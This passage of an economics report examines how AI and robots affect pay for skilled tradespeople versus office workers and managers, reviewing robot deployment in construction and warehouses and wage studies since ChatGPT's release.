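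AI's results on freelance work are improving too. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8 percent. Better software for running the models accounts for part of the increase. The projects have a clear brief and a finished product, so they resemble the work of a junior designer or analyst more than that of a manager who writes the brief.

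### From productivity to pay

Suppose a trial shows that AI makes office workers 25 percent more productive, a gain within the range del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give for field experiments. If nobody changes jobs and AI does no work on its own, the office premium in the two-input model would fall from 50 to 20 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but rise to 81 percent at an elasticity of 6. The trial does not measure the elasticity, so it cannot show whether the gap will widen or narrow.

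A trial also compares people with and without AI at a time when most of their competitors lack it. A consultant who writes plans faster than rival firms can take on more clients at the same fee. Once every firm has the tool, clients can demand lower fees, and the consultant may do more work for the same income. To measure that effect, researchers have to follow pay across whole occupations after employers adopt AI.

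## Robots and AI assistance in the skilled trades

Most forecasts that AI will raise electricians' pay relative to managers' assume that machines will stay bad at electricians' work. Robots could eliminate this relative gain by doing the work, and AI could reduce it without robots by guiding less-trained people through repairs.

### Why a repair is harder than factory work

An engineer can arrange a factory around a robot so that each part arrives in the same place at the same angle and a fence keeps people away. The robot repeats one task thousands of times, which justifies the cost of programming it. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) describes an eight-hour trial in which a Chinese factory robot completed 2,283 tasks, or one every 12.6 seconds. A plumber might visit four or five houses in that time and find a different problem in each.

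Plumbers in old houses often don't know where a pipe runs until they open the wall. Much of the work depends on touch, such as feeling whether a corroded fitting is about to turn or snap. It also takes place under sinks and in crawl spaces, where there is little room for a robot and its battery. A robot strong enough to loosen a seized fitting could also injure someone, and fencing it off from people, as factories do, is impractical in a family's kitchen.

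Small error rates add up over a long repair. Suppose a repair has 30 steps and a robot gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If it can't recover from mistakes, it finishes 55 percent of repairs. To finish 97 percent, it would need to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time.

Some mistakes are also expensive. A warehouse worker can pick up a box that a robot drops, but a loose electrical connection inside a wall may start a fire months later. The contractor's license and insurance cover that risk when an electrician does the work. Insurers have long records of claims involving electricians and almost none for repair robots.

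New buildings are somewhat easier for robots than existing ones, because the walls are still open and there are digital plans. But construction sites are still among the hardest places for autonomous machines, according to an industry interview by Athow and Hale (2026), *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments*. Workers there constantly adapt to conditions the plans did not cover. *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (2026) treats this improvisation as a separate research problem.

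### What factory robots did to manual pay

The best-known estimate of robots' effect on pay is from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which covers the United States from 1990 to 2007. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure to robots:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of the zone's jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry)

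A zone's exposure to robots is a sum over 19 industries, with the robot figures adjusted for each industry's growth. If a tenth of a zone's workers make cars and carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers, the car industry contributes 2 to the zone's exposure.

American industries might have bought robots because they were already struggling, which would make robots look more harmful than they were. To avoid this bias, the researchers predicted American adoption from robot use in the same industries in five European countries that were ahead in robotics. The estimates could still be biased if something else, such as Chinese imports, hurt those industries on both continents, but controlling for those imports hardly changed the results. Wages in the most exposed zones had also not been falling behind between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

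"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a US commuting zone's hourly wages by 0.77 percent and the share of its population in work by 0.39 percentage points, relative to other zones. Nationally, it estimates that wages fell by 0.42 percent and the share in work by 0.2 points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. The national effect is smaller because people everywhere benefit from cheaper goods. It is also less certain because it comes from a model that assumes, for example, that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over.

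American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the average wage loss was small. Across all workers, wages fell clearly only below the 35th percentile, but among those without a college degree the losses extended up to the 85th. Machinists, welders, assemblers and material handlers were among those who lost jobs. Robots therefore widened the gap between manual workers and managers, though office workers did not gain. Construction employment also fell in areas more exposed to robots, probably because people there had less to spend.

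Later robots may have had a different effect. In *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, Chung and Lee (2023) studied the same 722 zones from 2005 to 2016 and found that robots reduced local jobs and wages in the earlier years but raised them in the later ones. ITIF (2023), a think tank that promotes new technology, reports the later gain as 13 to 16 jobs per robot. However, when Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their data to 2014, the wage loss grew from 0.77 to 1.13 percent, which conflicts with Chung and Lee's findings for some of the same years.

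Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, compared American factories that adopted robots between 2010 and 2022 with similar factories that did not. Employment rose about 15 percent at the factories that adopted robots and fell at the others, so some of the gain probably came from competitors. Adopters also asked for more maintenance and technical skills. This suggests that factory robots help the electricians and mechanics who maintain them and hurt the welders whose tasks the robots do.

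### Robots on building sites

Most construction robots do one repetitive task alongside a worker. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small, adaptable machines of this kind have been the most successful, although that is starting to change. In a survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds, cited in the trade magazine Contractor (2026), contractors' use of robots more than doubled in 2026.

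Several of these robots have moved beyond demonstrations. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) lists SAM, a semi-automated bricklayer; MULE, a machine that helps workers lift heavy materials; and Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects sites. The toolmaker Hilti sells a robot that drills ceiling holes at positions taken from a digital building plan. This saves electricians and plumbers a tiring job, but they still run the cables and hang the pipes.

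*This Robot Finishes Drywall 3X Faster Than Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a robot whose maker has raised $20 million to teach it more trades. Large flat walls are easy for a robot, and the claimed speed may not include the time a crew spends moving the machine and finishing corners.

Other robots are still experiments. *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) reviews a first test in which robots screwing boards to ceilings succeeded about 78 percent of the time. Engineers have been developing mobile bricklaying robots since at least 1996, but the work in *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (2026) is still a research demonstration.

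Singapore has gone further than most places in using construction robots because its government wants builders to rely less on foreign workers. Ng (2026) reports in *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch* that builders there use more than 25 types of robots on 60 projects. High costs and unproven technology still limit adoption, even though public agencies promote it.

### Humanoid robots in paid work

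A humanoid robot could in principle use a tradesperson's tools and ladders, so one machine might do many jobs. As of August 2026, no humanoids were working on construction sites, according to the perception-and-action paper. Research there is still about basic abilities such as navigation. For *CORNAV* (2026), a building firm lent researchers a humanoid and gave them access to a site to study how it finds its way around.

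Humanoid robots are used commercially in warehouses and factories. The best-documented example is Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics. Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes since 2024 at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility says Digit is about 98 percent accurate there "while on-task", which may exclude stoppages. Neither company publishes how many boxes a robot moves per hour or how often a person has to help. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, Digit can carry up to 35 pounds and is also used for loading machines and sorting.

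Agility's Digit robot is still in limited use. Nexithon Technologies found that in October 2026 Agility had three robots at GXO and nine customer sites with commitments, and that it had earned only $174,362 in the first half of the year. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the blog New Market Pitch, reports that every Digit works in a cage or separate zone because it can't yet detect people. This separation rules out most repair work.

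Agility's largest order is for 1,000 robots over three years, at more than $300 million, or about $100,000 per robot per year. The order comes from one customer with ties to Agility and depends on technical milestones. At that price, a robot working two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, costs $25 an hour, and one working a single shift costs $50. The median plumber's wage is about $31 an hour, before benefits. Even if a robot could do repair work, it would spend much of its day in a van, so it would cost more per useful hour than a warehouse robot.

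Global production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites the market research firm Counterpoint, which counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that the largest maker, AgiBot, had built 20,000 in total by September. Alex Zhou, founder of the Chinese robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 were really working.

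Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage estimate is based on about 120,000 industrial robots added in one country, mostly in factories built around the robots. The humanoids shipped so far are too few to have much effect on manual wages.

The American company Figure ran the closest test to a repair setting, putting its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed 56 percent of trials of tasks such as making beds and folding towels. A version trained without the company's data on human behavior completed 9 percent. Better data can therefore quickly improve performance in new places, but mistakes in joining pipes do far more damage than mistakes in folding towels.

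| Task | Setting | Stage in 2026 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing drywall | Building sites | On sites, extent unclear | Three times human speed claimed |
| Screwing boards to ceilings | Test installation | Experiment | About 78% success in a first test |
| Moving boxes (Digit) | Warehouse | Paid use, three robots | About 98% accuracy "while on-task" |
| Making a seat-belt part | Chinese factory | Trial | 2,283 tasks without an error; 12.9 seconds each, down from 18 |
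| Household chores (Figure) | 30 unfamiliar homes | Company test | 56% of trials completed |

### Moving trade work into factories

Builders can also move work into factories, where robots can do some of it. A contractor can order prefabricated bathroom units, pipe assemblies and wired wall panels, which a smaller crew then connects on site. Prefabrication also simplifies the remaining site work. One of the robots that Ng describes in Singapore, for example, installs lightweight concrete wall panels by lifting the same standard object into place many times. *AI is moving onto the construction site* (2026), in the magazine The Infinite Loop, promotes a similar plan by the company All3 to use robots on housing in Koblenz, Germany. The magazine belongs to Nebius, which sells AI computing, so its claims of lower costs are promotional and remain unproven until the buildings are finished.

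Prefabrication could lower demand for site plumbers even without robots. Suppose the plumbing in a new apartment takes 100 hours, and a builder moves 60 of them to a factory. That leaves 40 hours for site plumbers, and the factory can train people in a few weeks to make one type of assembly. If robots later halve the factory hours, the total falls to 70. Cheaper apartments might lead to more building, but builders would have to build two and a half times as many apartments to give site plumbers as much work as before.

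Robots mainly threaten the jobs of people who work on new buildings, especially large ones with repeated layouts. A plumber who repairs 1920s houses is largely safe, because each pipe has to fit what is already there.

### AI guidance for tradespeople

Tradespeople already use AI for advice. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) classified about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. Nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no use, but car and industrial mechanics used AI to interpret test results, debug wiring and inspect parts for wear. They sent or requested images and video more than twice as often as other workers. Axios' *Google* (2026) adds that electricians looked for wiring diagrams.

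Surveys also find wide use, although companies that sell to the trades paid for them. KRDO, a Colorado news station, reports that about 40 percent of more than 400 tradespeople surveyed by the software company Housecall Pro said they actively used AI. Plumbing & Mechanical reports that a survey by the company Bourne AI found that 42 percent of workers in heating, plumbing, electrical and facilities jobs used consumer AI at work.

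Using AI to diagnose faults could raise or lower pay. Finding the fault is usually the hardest part of a repair, and in Autor and Thompson's theory, pay falls when machines take over a job's hardest tasks. But a mechanic who asks AI about a test result still has to know which test to run and whether the answer makes sense. Google's researchers measured only AI use, not whether the repair succeeded or took less time.

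The productivity figures come from vendors. Fortune (2025) quotes Hawkinson of BrightAI, which sells AI software for field work, as claiming gains of 20 to 30 percent within three to six months. If a whole trade's productivity rose that much, its relative pay would rise by about 7 to 10 percent, based on Althoff and Reichardt's elasticity between occupations.

This calculation assumes that the number of workers stays the same, but AI might also increase it by shortening training. Suppose a trade has 100,000 qualified workers, 2,500 more qualify each year, and each works for 40 years. If AI lets apprentices work alone two years sooner, the trade gains 5,000 workers, or 5 percent, and relative pay falls by about 3 percent. Pay would fall further if the shorter training attracted more people. Licensing rules would prevent much of this unless states changed them.

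There is little direct evidence on whether novices with AI can do skilled manual work. In a biology laboratory trial described in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, novices with a language model succeeded at growing cells 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.3 percent for novices who had only the internet. The model did not substantially raise the share who completed the whole series of procedures. The internet is a useful baseline because apprentices without AI can already watch repair videos. But lab work differs from trades such as plumbing, and newer models that can process live video from a phone camera might help more.

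Researchers could run the same kind of trial in the trades. In *Exploring the Impact of Augmented Reality on Work Performance*, Chaudhari, Goodrum and colleagues tested headsets that display a building design in three dimensions. They had both industry workers and novices assemble full-scale mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems. A similar trial with an AI guide, including an unfamiliar fault to diagnose, would show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts.

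Householders who use AI for repairs also compete with tradespeople. In a British survey reported by Insight DIY, 70 percent of people who used AI for a home repair or installation said they finished it successfully, and 7 percent said they could not. The most common jobs included unclogging drains, bleeding radiators and changing lightbulbs, and people would have done many of these themselves anyway. The survey had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many plumbers' visits AI replaced. If householders do more of the easy jobs, plumbers will lose some short visits and keep the harder ones.

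### Forecasts

Christopher Stanton, a Harvard economist, doubts that robots will be doing repairs soon. He told Krane, in *Christopher Stanton on What 'Reshaped, Not Replaced' Really Means for the Trades*, that serving on a robotics company's advisory board had shown him how hard and expensive it is to automate work that needs dexterity. He expects AI to act more like a mentor, helping first-year technicians work alone sooner. In some firms, veterans might gain more than novices if AI takes over the ordering and paperwork that fill much of their day. Stanton also advises Bluon, a company that sells AI tools to heating and cooling technicians, so he has an interest in this outcome.

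Robot makers and their customers are more optimistic, but the dates they give are for warehouses and factories. Agility aims to have up to 25 customer sites by the end of 2027 and to release its next robot widely at about the same time. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports that GXO and Apptronik plan to roll out up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. In China, the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies want the capacity to deploy on the order of ten thousand humanoids by the end of 2026.

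None of these forecasts gives a date for a robot that can rewire a house, and Moravec's and Krugman's earlier guesses were decades apart. New Market Pitch expects the international safety standard for robots like Digit to be ready in three or four years, about when someone starting an electrical apprenticeship now would qualify. Robot makers would still have to show that their machines could do the repairs.

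## Wage data since the release of ChatGPT

Few robots do skilled trade work yet, so any effect of AI on the pay gap should so far have come mostly through office pay. American wage records now cover more than three years since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Several groups of economists have used them to compare how wages changed after the release in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could do little.

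### The college premium since 2022

The college wage premium, which had hardly changed since 2000, has started to fall. The economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, to estimate that it fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to the abstract in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. These figures are probably log gaps, the usual measure in this research. If so, graduates earned about 87 percent more than workers without a degree in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026 (exp(0.626) ≈ 1.87 and exp(0.575) ≈ 1.78).

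They then used the standard supply-and-demand equation to work out how demand for graduates must have changed. Rearranged, it gives

change in D = σ × change in log premium + change in log supply of graduates

where D is relative demand and σ is the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. They conclude that D fell, the first sustained fall in a series that begins in 1914. How far it fell depends heavily on σ. If the supply of graduates relative to other workers grew by 0.10 in logs over the four years, D fell by about 0.03 at an elasticity of 2.5 and by about 0.21 at an elasticity of 6. Those are the values that Bengali and colleagues estimated for the years before and after 1997. They also estimated that changes in demand had been lowering the premium since around 2010, so whether the recent fall is the first depends on the equation.

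Graduates' wage premium fell from 87 to 78 percent, or by 0.051 in logs. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín attribute about 28 percent of that fall, or 0.014, to AI exposure, which by itself would have cut the premium to 84 percent. By 2026, full exposure was associated with wages 0.086 lower in logs than no exposure. This implies that graduates' jobs score roughly 0.17 higher on an exposure scale from 0 to 1 (0.014 / 0.086).

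They call their result noncausal. Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract, wrote "I do not see AI as driving these changes" but gave no reasons. Another possible explanation is that new technologies are arriving more slowly, which makes the premium begin to reverse in the 2010s in the model by Hassan and colleagues. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, also finds that overall US wage inequality stopped rising around 2015 and has narrowed modestly since. But a slow trend explains a gradual decline better than a drop of five log points in four years, so something else probably happened after 2022.

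### Pay in exposed office jobs

In a second paper, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) look at individual jobs. They cover only office-heavy industries: information, finance, real estate, professional services, company headquarters and administrative support. Their sample excludes construction and manufacturing, so they do not compare managers with electricians.

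They used two sources. One is the federal employer survey for 2018 to 2025, which gives median hourly pay for 431 occupations in 37 industries. The other is Revelio, a commercial database of online résumés and professional profiles, which runs to June 2026 and lets them compare jobs within a single firm. For the employer survey, the method amounts to estimating

ln(wage) = job effect + industry-by-year effect + b × exposure × after + c × remote × after

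where "after" is 1 from 2023 onward and 0 before, exposure is the score from Eloundou and colleagues, and "remote" is the share of the occupation's job advertisements that offered remote work before ChatGPT. The job effect removes permanent pay differences, and the industry-by-year effect removes anything that raised or lowered pay across a whole industry in a given year. What remains is whether pay in exposed jobs fell behind pay in less exposed jobs in the same industry. With Revelio, they compared jobs in the same firm and also removed changes common to each metropolitan area.

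The estimates compare jobs with high exposure to AI (the 90th percentile) to jobs with low exposure (the 10th). In the employer survey, ChatGPT lowered the median wage in high-exposure jobs by 4.9 percent relative to low-exposure jobs in 2025, assuming wages in both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. In Revelio, starting pay for new positions was 10.8 percent lower by 2026, and pay in job advertisements was 8.7 percent lower. Starting pay reacts sooner because employers can offer less to new hires without cutting anyone's wage.

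The table converts their yearly estimates into percentages. An asterisk marks those that are statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Pay in high-exposure jobs, relative to low | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage, employer survey | −2.2% | −6.7%* | −4.9%* | – |
| Starting pay, all levels | −3.9%* | −4.1%* | −7.7%* | −10.8%* |
| Starting pay, junior positions | −2.5%* | −3.4%* | −5.4%* | −7.5%* |
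| Starting pay, mid-level positions | −2.5%* | −1.7%* | −1.5%* | −3.2%* |
| Starting pay, senior positions | −2.9%* | −1.7% | −1.3% | −1.8% |

In 2023, pay in jobs exposed to AI fell about equally at every level of seniority. Few firms could have reorganized their work around AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, so a general slump in office hiring is a plausible cause of the drop. Afterward, senior pay partly recovered while junior pay kept falling. This divergence fits an effect of AI better than the initial drop does, since drafting, summarizing and basic analysis make up more of a junior's job than a senior's.

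The 10.8 percent fall for all positions is larger than the fall at any of the three levels. Some of it may reflect a change in which positions firms filled rather than lower pay for the same position. The three breakdowns also use different samples and weights, and they exclude top executives. The figures by level are therefore a better guide to what an individual worker lost. Adjusting for new hires' sex, race, education and experience hardly changed the overall result.

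The official figures are less robust. Azar and colleagues gave extra weight to jobs whose exposure is unusual for their type of occupation and industry, to avoid simply comparing accountants with cleaners. Without this weighting, the average loss after 2022 shrinks from 4.6 percent to about 1 percent, which is still statistically significant but small enough that a modest bias could produce it. The survey also pools several years' responses, which blurs the timing.

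They found no detectable change in employment, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Their central estimate is a fall of about 11 percent in high-exposure jobs relative to low-exposure jobs, with a margin of error from a 28 percent fall to a 10 percent rise. The evidence of a decline is clearer among the youngest workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the three least exposed fifths.

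The fall in pay seems to be tied more to low rank than to youth. Starting pay fell for junior positions exposed to AI in every age group, and the largest estimated fall was for people over 40. These workers have often spent their careers in support roles and may find it harder than recent graduates to move into other work.

The first version of the paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared whole firms rather than jobs within them. It estimated wage losses of 6.3 percent for junior positions and 5.9 percent for mid-level ones, and claimed to provide causal evidence. The current version estimates a mid-level loss less than half the junior one and draws more cautious conclusions.

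### Fewer moves between employers

People often get a raise by changing employers, and workers in exposed jobs now change employers less often. In the Revelio data, the share of workers leaving their employer in a given year fell by 3.0 percentage points in high-exposure jobs relative to low-exposure ones, or 18.6 percent of its earlier level. Almost all of the fall was in moves straight to another job. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, use government surveys of households and employers and find a similar decline in job switching among highly exposed workers.

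Azar and colleagues argue that this gave employers more power to hold down wages. To measure it, they estimated how strongly a higher wage discourages people from leaving. In the most exposed fifth of the workforce, a wage 1 percent higher used to reduce departures by about 5.2 percent and now reduces them by about 2.9 percent. A standard formula turns this into the amount by which a worker's contribution exceeds their pay:

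excess over the wage = 1 / (2 × responsiveness)

The gap between the revenue a worker adds and the worker's wage rises from 9.7 percent of the wage to 17.0 percent. Someone who adds $100,000 a year to a firm's revenue would have earned about $91,200 before and would earn about $85,500 now, a fall of 6 percent.

The same calculation for the least exposed fifth gives a fall from about $78,900 to $73,000, or 7 percent. So employers' power grew proportionally most over exposed workers, but that does not explain why those workers lost ground to others. Lower demand for their work is a better explanation. Azar and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and accept that weaker demand and greater employer power probably operate together.

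### What experience pays in exposed jobs

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compares 205 occupations and finds no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since late 2022. Average weekly pay rose 16.7 percent in computer systems design, a heavily exposed industry, and 7.5 percent nationally.

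Part of the disagreement comes from what each method removes. If software firms raise everyone's pay, Davis counts the raise, but the industry-by-year effects of Azar and colleagues remove it. Both results can be true, because pay in exposed industries can keep up with the rest of the economy while the most exposed jobs within each firm fall behind. Electricians usually work in other industries, so a raise across all of finance or software widens the pay gap between them and managers there, but a within-industry comparison leaves out that change.

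Davis then compared jobs by their experience premium, which is how much more an experienced worker earns than a new one. The median premium is 40 percent, but it is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. Among jobs with no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points lower for a job one standard deviation more exposed to AI. At the median premium there was almost no effect, and at the 90th percentile wage growth was 0.2 points higher. On these figures, the effect turns positive at a premium of around 50 percent.

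Davis interprets this as AI replacing textbook knowledge and complementing judgment gained on the job, and concludes that the experience premium is rising in exposed occupations. But Davis measured each occupation's premium only once, so the data do not directly show that it rose. They show that pay grew faster in exposed jobs where experience was already valuable, which could happen without any change in the premium.

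In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) use the Current Population Survey up to June 2026 to estimate how much a year of schooling and a year of experience added to pay before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes financial managers, lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction laborers and waiters.

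In exposed jobs, the wage gain from a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points, from 7.5 to about 6.9, while it did not change in other jobs. Over four years of college, that cuts a graduate's wage lead over a less educated colleague in the same occupation from about 35 percent to about 32 percent. A typical graduate with fifteen years' experience in an exposed job earned about 3 percent less than the earlier pattern implied.

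The wage return to an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers with three years' experience and fell by 0.12 log points for those with twenty-five. The change turned from positive to negative at about eighteen years. Cumulatively, workers with eighteen years' experience gained nearly 3 percent relative to newcomers, and those with twenty-five years kept most of that gain. This agrees with the Revelio data, in which senior pay held up better than junior pay.

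The late-career finding is less certain because the returns for people with twenty-five years' experience may already have been changing gradually before 2022. The early-career gain is much weaker when the researchers use the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and it could also have come from firms hiring fewer weak beginners.

### Whether low-paid or well-paid workers lose more

Edlich and Slok (2026), in a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management called *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, measured jobs' exposure to AI by what people use it for. They matched Anthropic's records of Claude use to wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In the heavily exposed jobs, real wages after 2023 were 6.7 percent lower than the pattern in other jobs implied. They detected no effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lost a combined $28 billion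 a year, or about $4,800 each.

The loss was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7 percent. It was 4 percent in the third quarter and 2.8 percent in the top quarter, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Management and professional jobs together had a loss of about 4 percent, also a borderline result. The estimate for blue-collar jobs is too imprecise to be of much use because people in those jobs hardly use Claude for their work.

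These breakdowns rest on very few jobs. According to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, only 11 occupations counted as heavily exposed, among them computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. Splitting them into four pay groups leaves two or three in each, so a few bad years for call centers could account for much of the loss in the lowest-paid group. The paper is also unclear about what the 6.7 percent means. Edlich and Slok say they compare jobs above and below an exposure cutoff, but their equation uses the exposure score itself. If the equation is right, 6.7 percent is the loss for a job that AI does entirely, and the most exposed job in the data lost about 5 percent.

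Axios also points out that data-center construction has raised pay for electricians and building workers, who are in Apollo's comparison group. The comparison could therefore overstate AI's harm to office pay. This matters less for the pay gap itself, which narrows whether office workers lose or electricians gain.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Revelio Labs' *The Wage Divide is Widening Again and AI May Be to Blame* (2025) reports that advertised salaries grew by more than 30 percent in the top quarter and about 10 percent in the bottom quarter between January 2023 and late 2025. Among low-paid occupations, those with more AI use had slower growth, but the link was weak among well-paid ones. Workers in the top quarter received far less than a 30 percent raise over this period, and the company reports a 53 percent increase in one year for well-paid arts and entertainment jobs,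 so the mix of advertised jobs probably changed. These figures therefore do not contradict household survey data in which the lowest-paid workers kept most of their pandemic gains.

Morgan Stanley's economists found in September 2026 that nearly 70 percent of people in jobs highly exposed to AI have a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10 percent in the least exposed jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*). Median pay is $97,000 in the first group and $46,000 in the second. But they argue that affluent Americans "may be safer than advertised" because they own shares. The top fifth of earners hold stock worth six times their annual labor income, and a 4 percent rise in their portfolios would make up for a 1 percent fall in pay. The economists also expect AI to threaten junior workers most and perhaps to raise the pay of experienced ones, according to InternetUA's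 *Morgan Stanley назвав тих, хто найбільше виграє від ШІ* (2026).

None of this is evidence that well-paid workers' wages have risen, but a manager whose salary falls by 2 percent while their shares in AI companies gain 10 percent can still move further ahead of an electrician who owns no shares.

### Remote work, interest rates and overhiring

Any of three other changes around the time ChatGPT appeared could have lowered pay in jobs exposed to AI. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, technology firms that had hired heavily in the pandemic laid people off, and remote work had become normal in many of the jobs that AI can help with.

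The timing of job postings supports an explanation other than AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet in which postings for jobs highly exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Postings for junior and senior roles then fell roughly in parallel. The paper points out that exposed occupations may be more sensitive to the economy. That would also explain why pay in 2023 fell about equally at every level.

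The wage studies deal with these rivals in different ways:

| Rival explanation | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Azar and colleagues compared estimates with and without a control for remote work | The loss after 2022 is similar or larger without the control |
| Interest rates and other shocks to firms | Azar and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm and year | Starting pay still falls |
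| A national slump in particular occupations | Azar and colleagues compared specialties within the same occupation and year | The estimated effect grows |
| Technology layoffs | Levy Yeyati and colleagues left out computer and mathematical jobs | The fall in the return to schooling shrinks only from 0.55 to 0.49 log points |
| The pandemic | Levy Yeyati and colleagues pretended that ChatGPT arrived in January 2020 | No effect |

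Comparing jobs within a firm does not completely rule out interest rates as a cause. When borrowing becomes expensive, a firm may cancel new projects and need fewer analysts but just as many receptionists, and the analysts' relative pay would fall even without AI. The comparison within occupations deals with this, because an occupation's specialties should be about equally sensitive to interest rates. In that comparison, pay fell most where a firm's mix of specialties was most exposed to AI. However, it leaves out the differences between occupations that matter for comparing managers with electricians.

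Overhiring is harder to rule out. Azar and colleagues found the largest pay losses in firms with more than 250 employees and in the information industry, which includes many of the technology firms that had grown fastest. Finance and professional services also had clear losses, so technology firms do not account for all of them. But nobody has a good measure of which firms hired too many people in 2021, and those firms may also be early users of AI.

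A change in the survey is another possible source of error. Until March 2023, the Census Bureau recorded anyone earning more than $2,884.61 a week as earning exactly that amount. In April 2023 it began replacing the cap with an average of the highest earners' actual pay. The change affects 11.5 percent of records in the most exposed jobs, compared with 0.7 percent in the least exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues applied the old cap to every year and got almost the same result, a fall of 0.53 log points. When they used the new figures without correction, the fall nearly vanished. Uncorrected, the change would raise the measured college premium after April 2023, so it cannot have caused the premium's fall and may have hidden part of it.

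Some researchers find no wage effect, or the opposite one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Absawy that uses the same survey and finds a rising education premium, though they suspect the rise comes partly from this change in the cap. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish administrative records and found no average effect on earnings, with a margin of error that excludes effects larger than 1 percent. Danish employers may set pay less flexibly than American ones, and the study covers workers who adopted chatbots rather than everyone in an exposed job, but its result is still a strong reason not to treat the American estimates as settled.

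### Which gap has narrowed

Graduates' pay lead over workers without degrees has narrowed since 2022, and AI probably explains a minority of the change. Junior office workers in exposed jobs have also lost ground to workers in less exposed jobs. AI is a more likely cause here, because their losses kept growing after senior pay had stabilized. Graduates and workers in exposed jobs overlap less than the debate about AI and college suggests. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37 percent of workers have no bachelor's degree, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). A payroll clerk who never went to college can lose as much as a graduate analyst, and the clerk's loss tends to widen graduates' pay lead.

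There is no comparable evidence that managers have lost ground to the skilled trades. The closest figures are for senior positions, which include many managers. In the earlier example, a manager earns $90,000, and a junior analyst and an electrician each earn $60,000. If the electrician's pay keeps up with that of the least exposed office jobs, a 7.5 percent loss lowers the analyst's pay to $55,500, and the electrician earns 8 percent more. A 1.8 percent loss lowers the manager's pay to about $88,400, which cuts the manager's lead over the electrician from 50 to 47 percent. Given the margin of error for senior positions, that lead could be from 42 to 52 percent.

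Changes in electricians' own pay may matter more, because a 2 percent loss for managers is small compared with the effect that a few years of strong or weak demand can have on electricians' earnings.

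## Pay and hiring in the skilled trades, 2022 to 2026

The trades now pay more than clerical jobs but less than management. In 2025 the median full-time electrician earned $1,376 a week, according to *Employed full time*, a series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. The median was $981 in office and administrative support and $1,847 in management, according to BLS's *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers by certification*.

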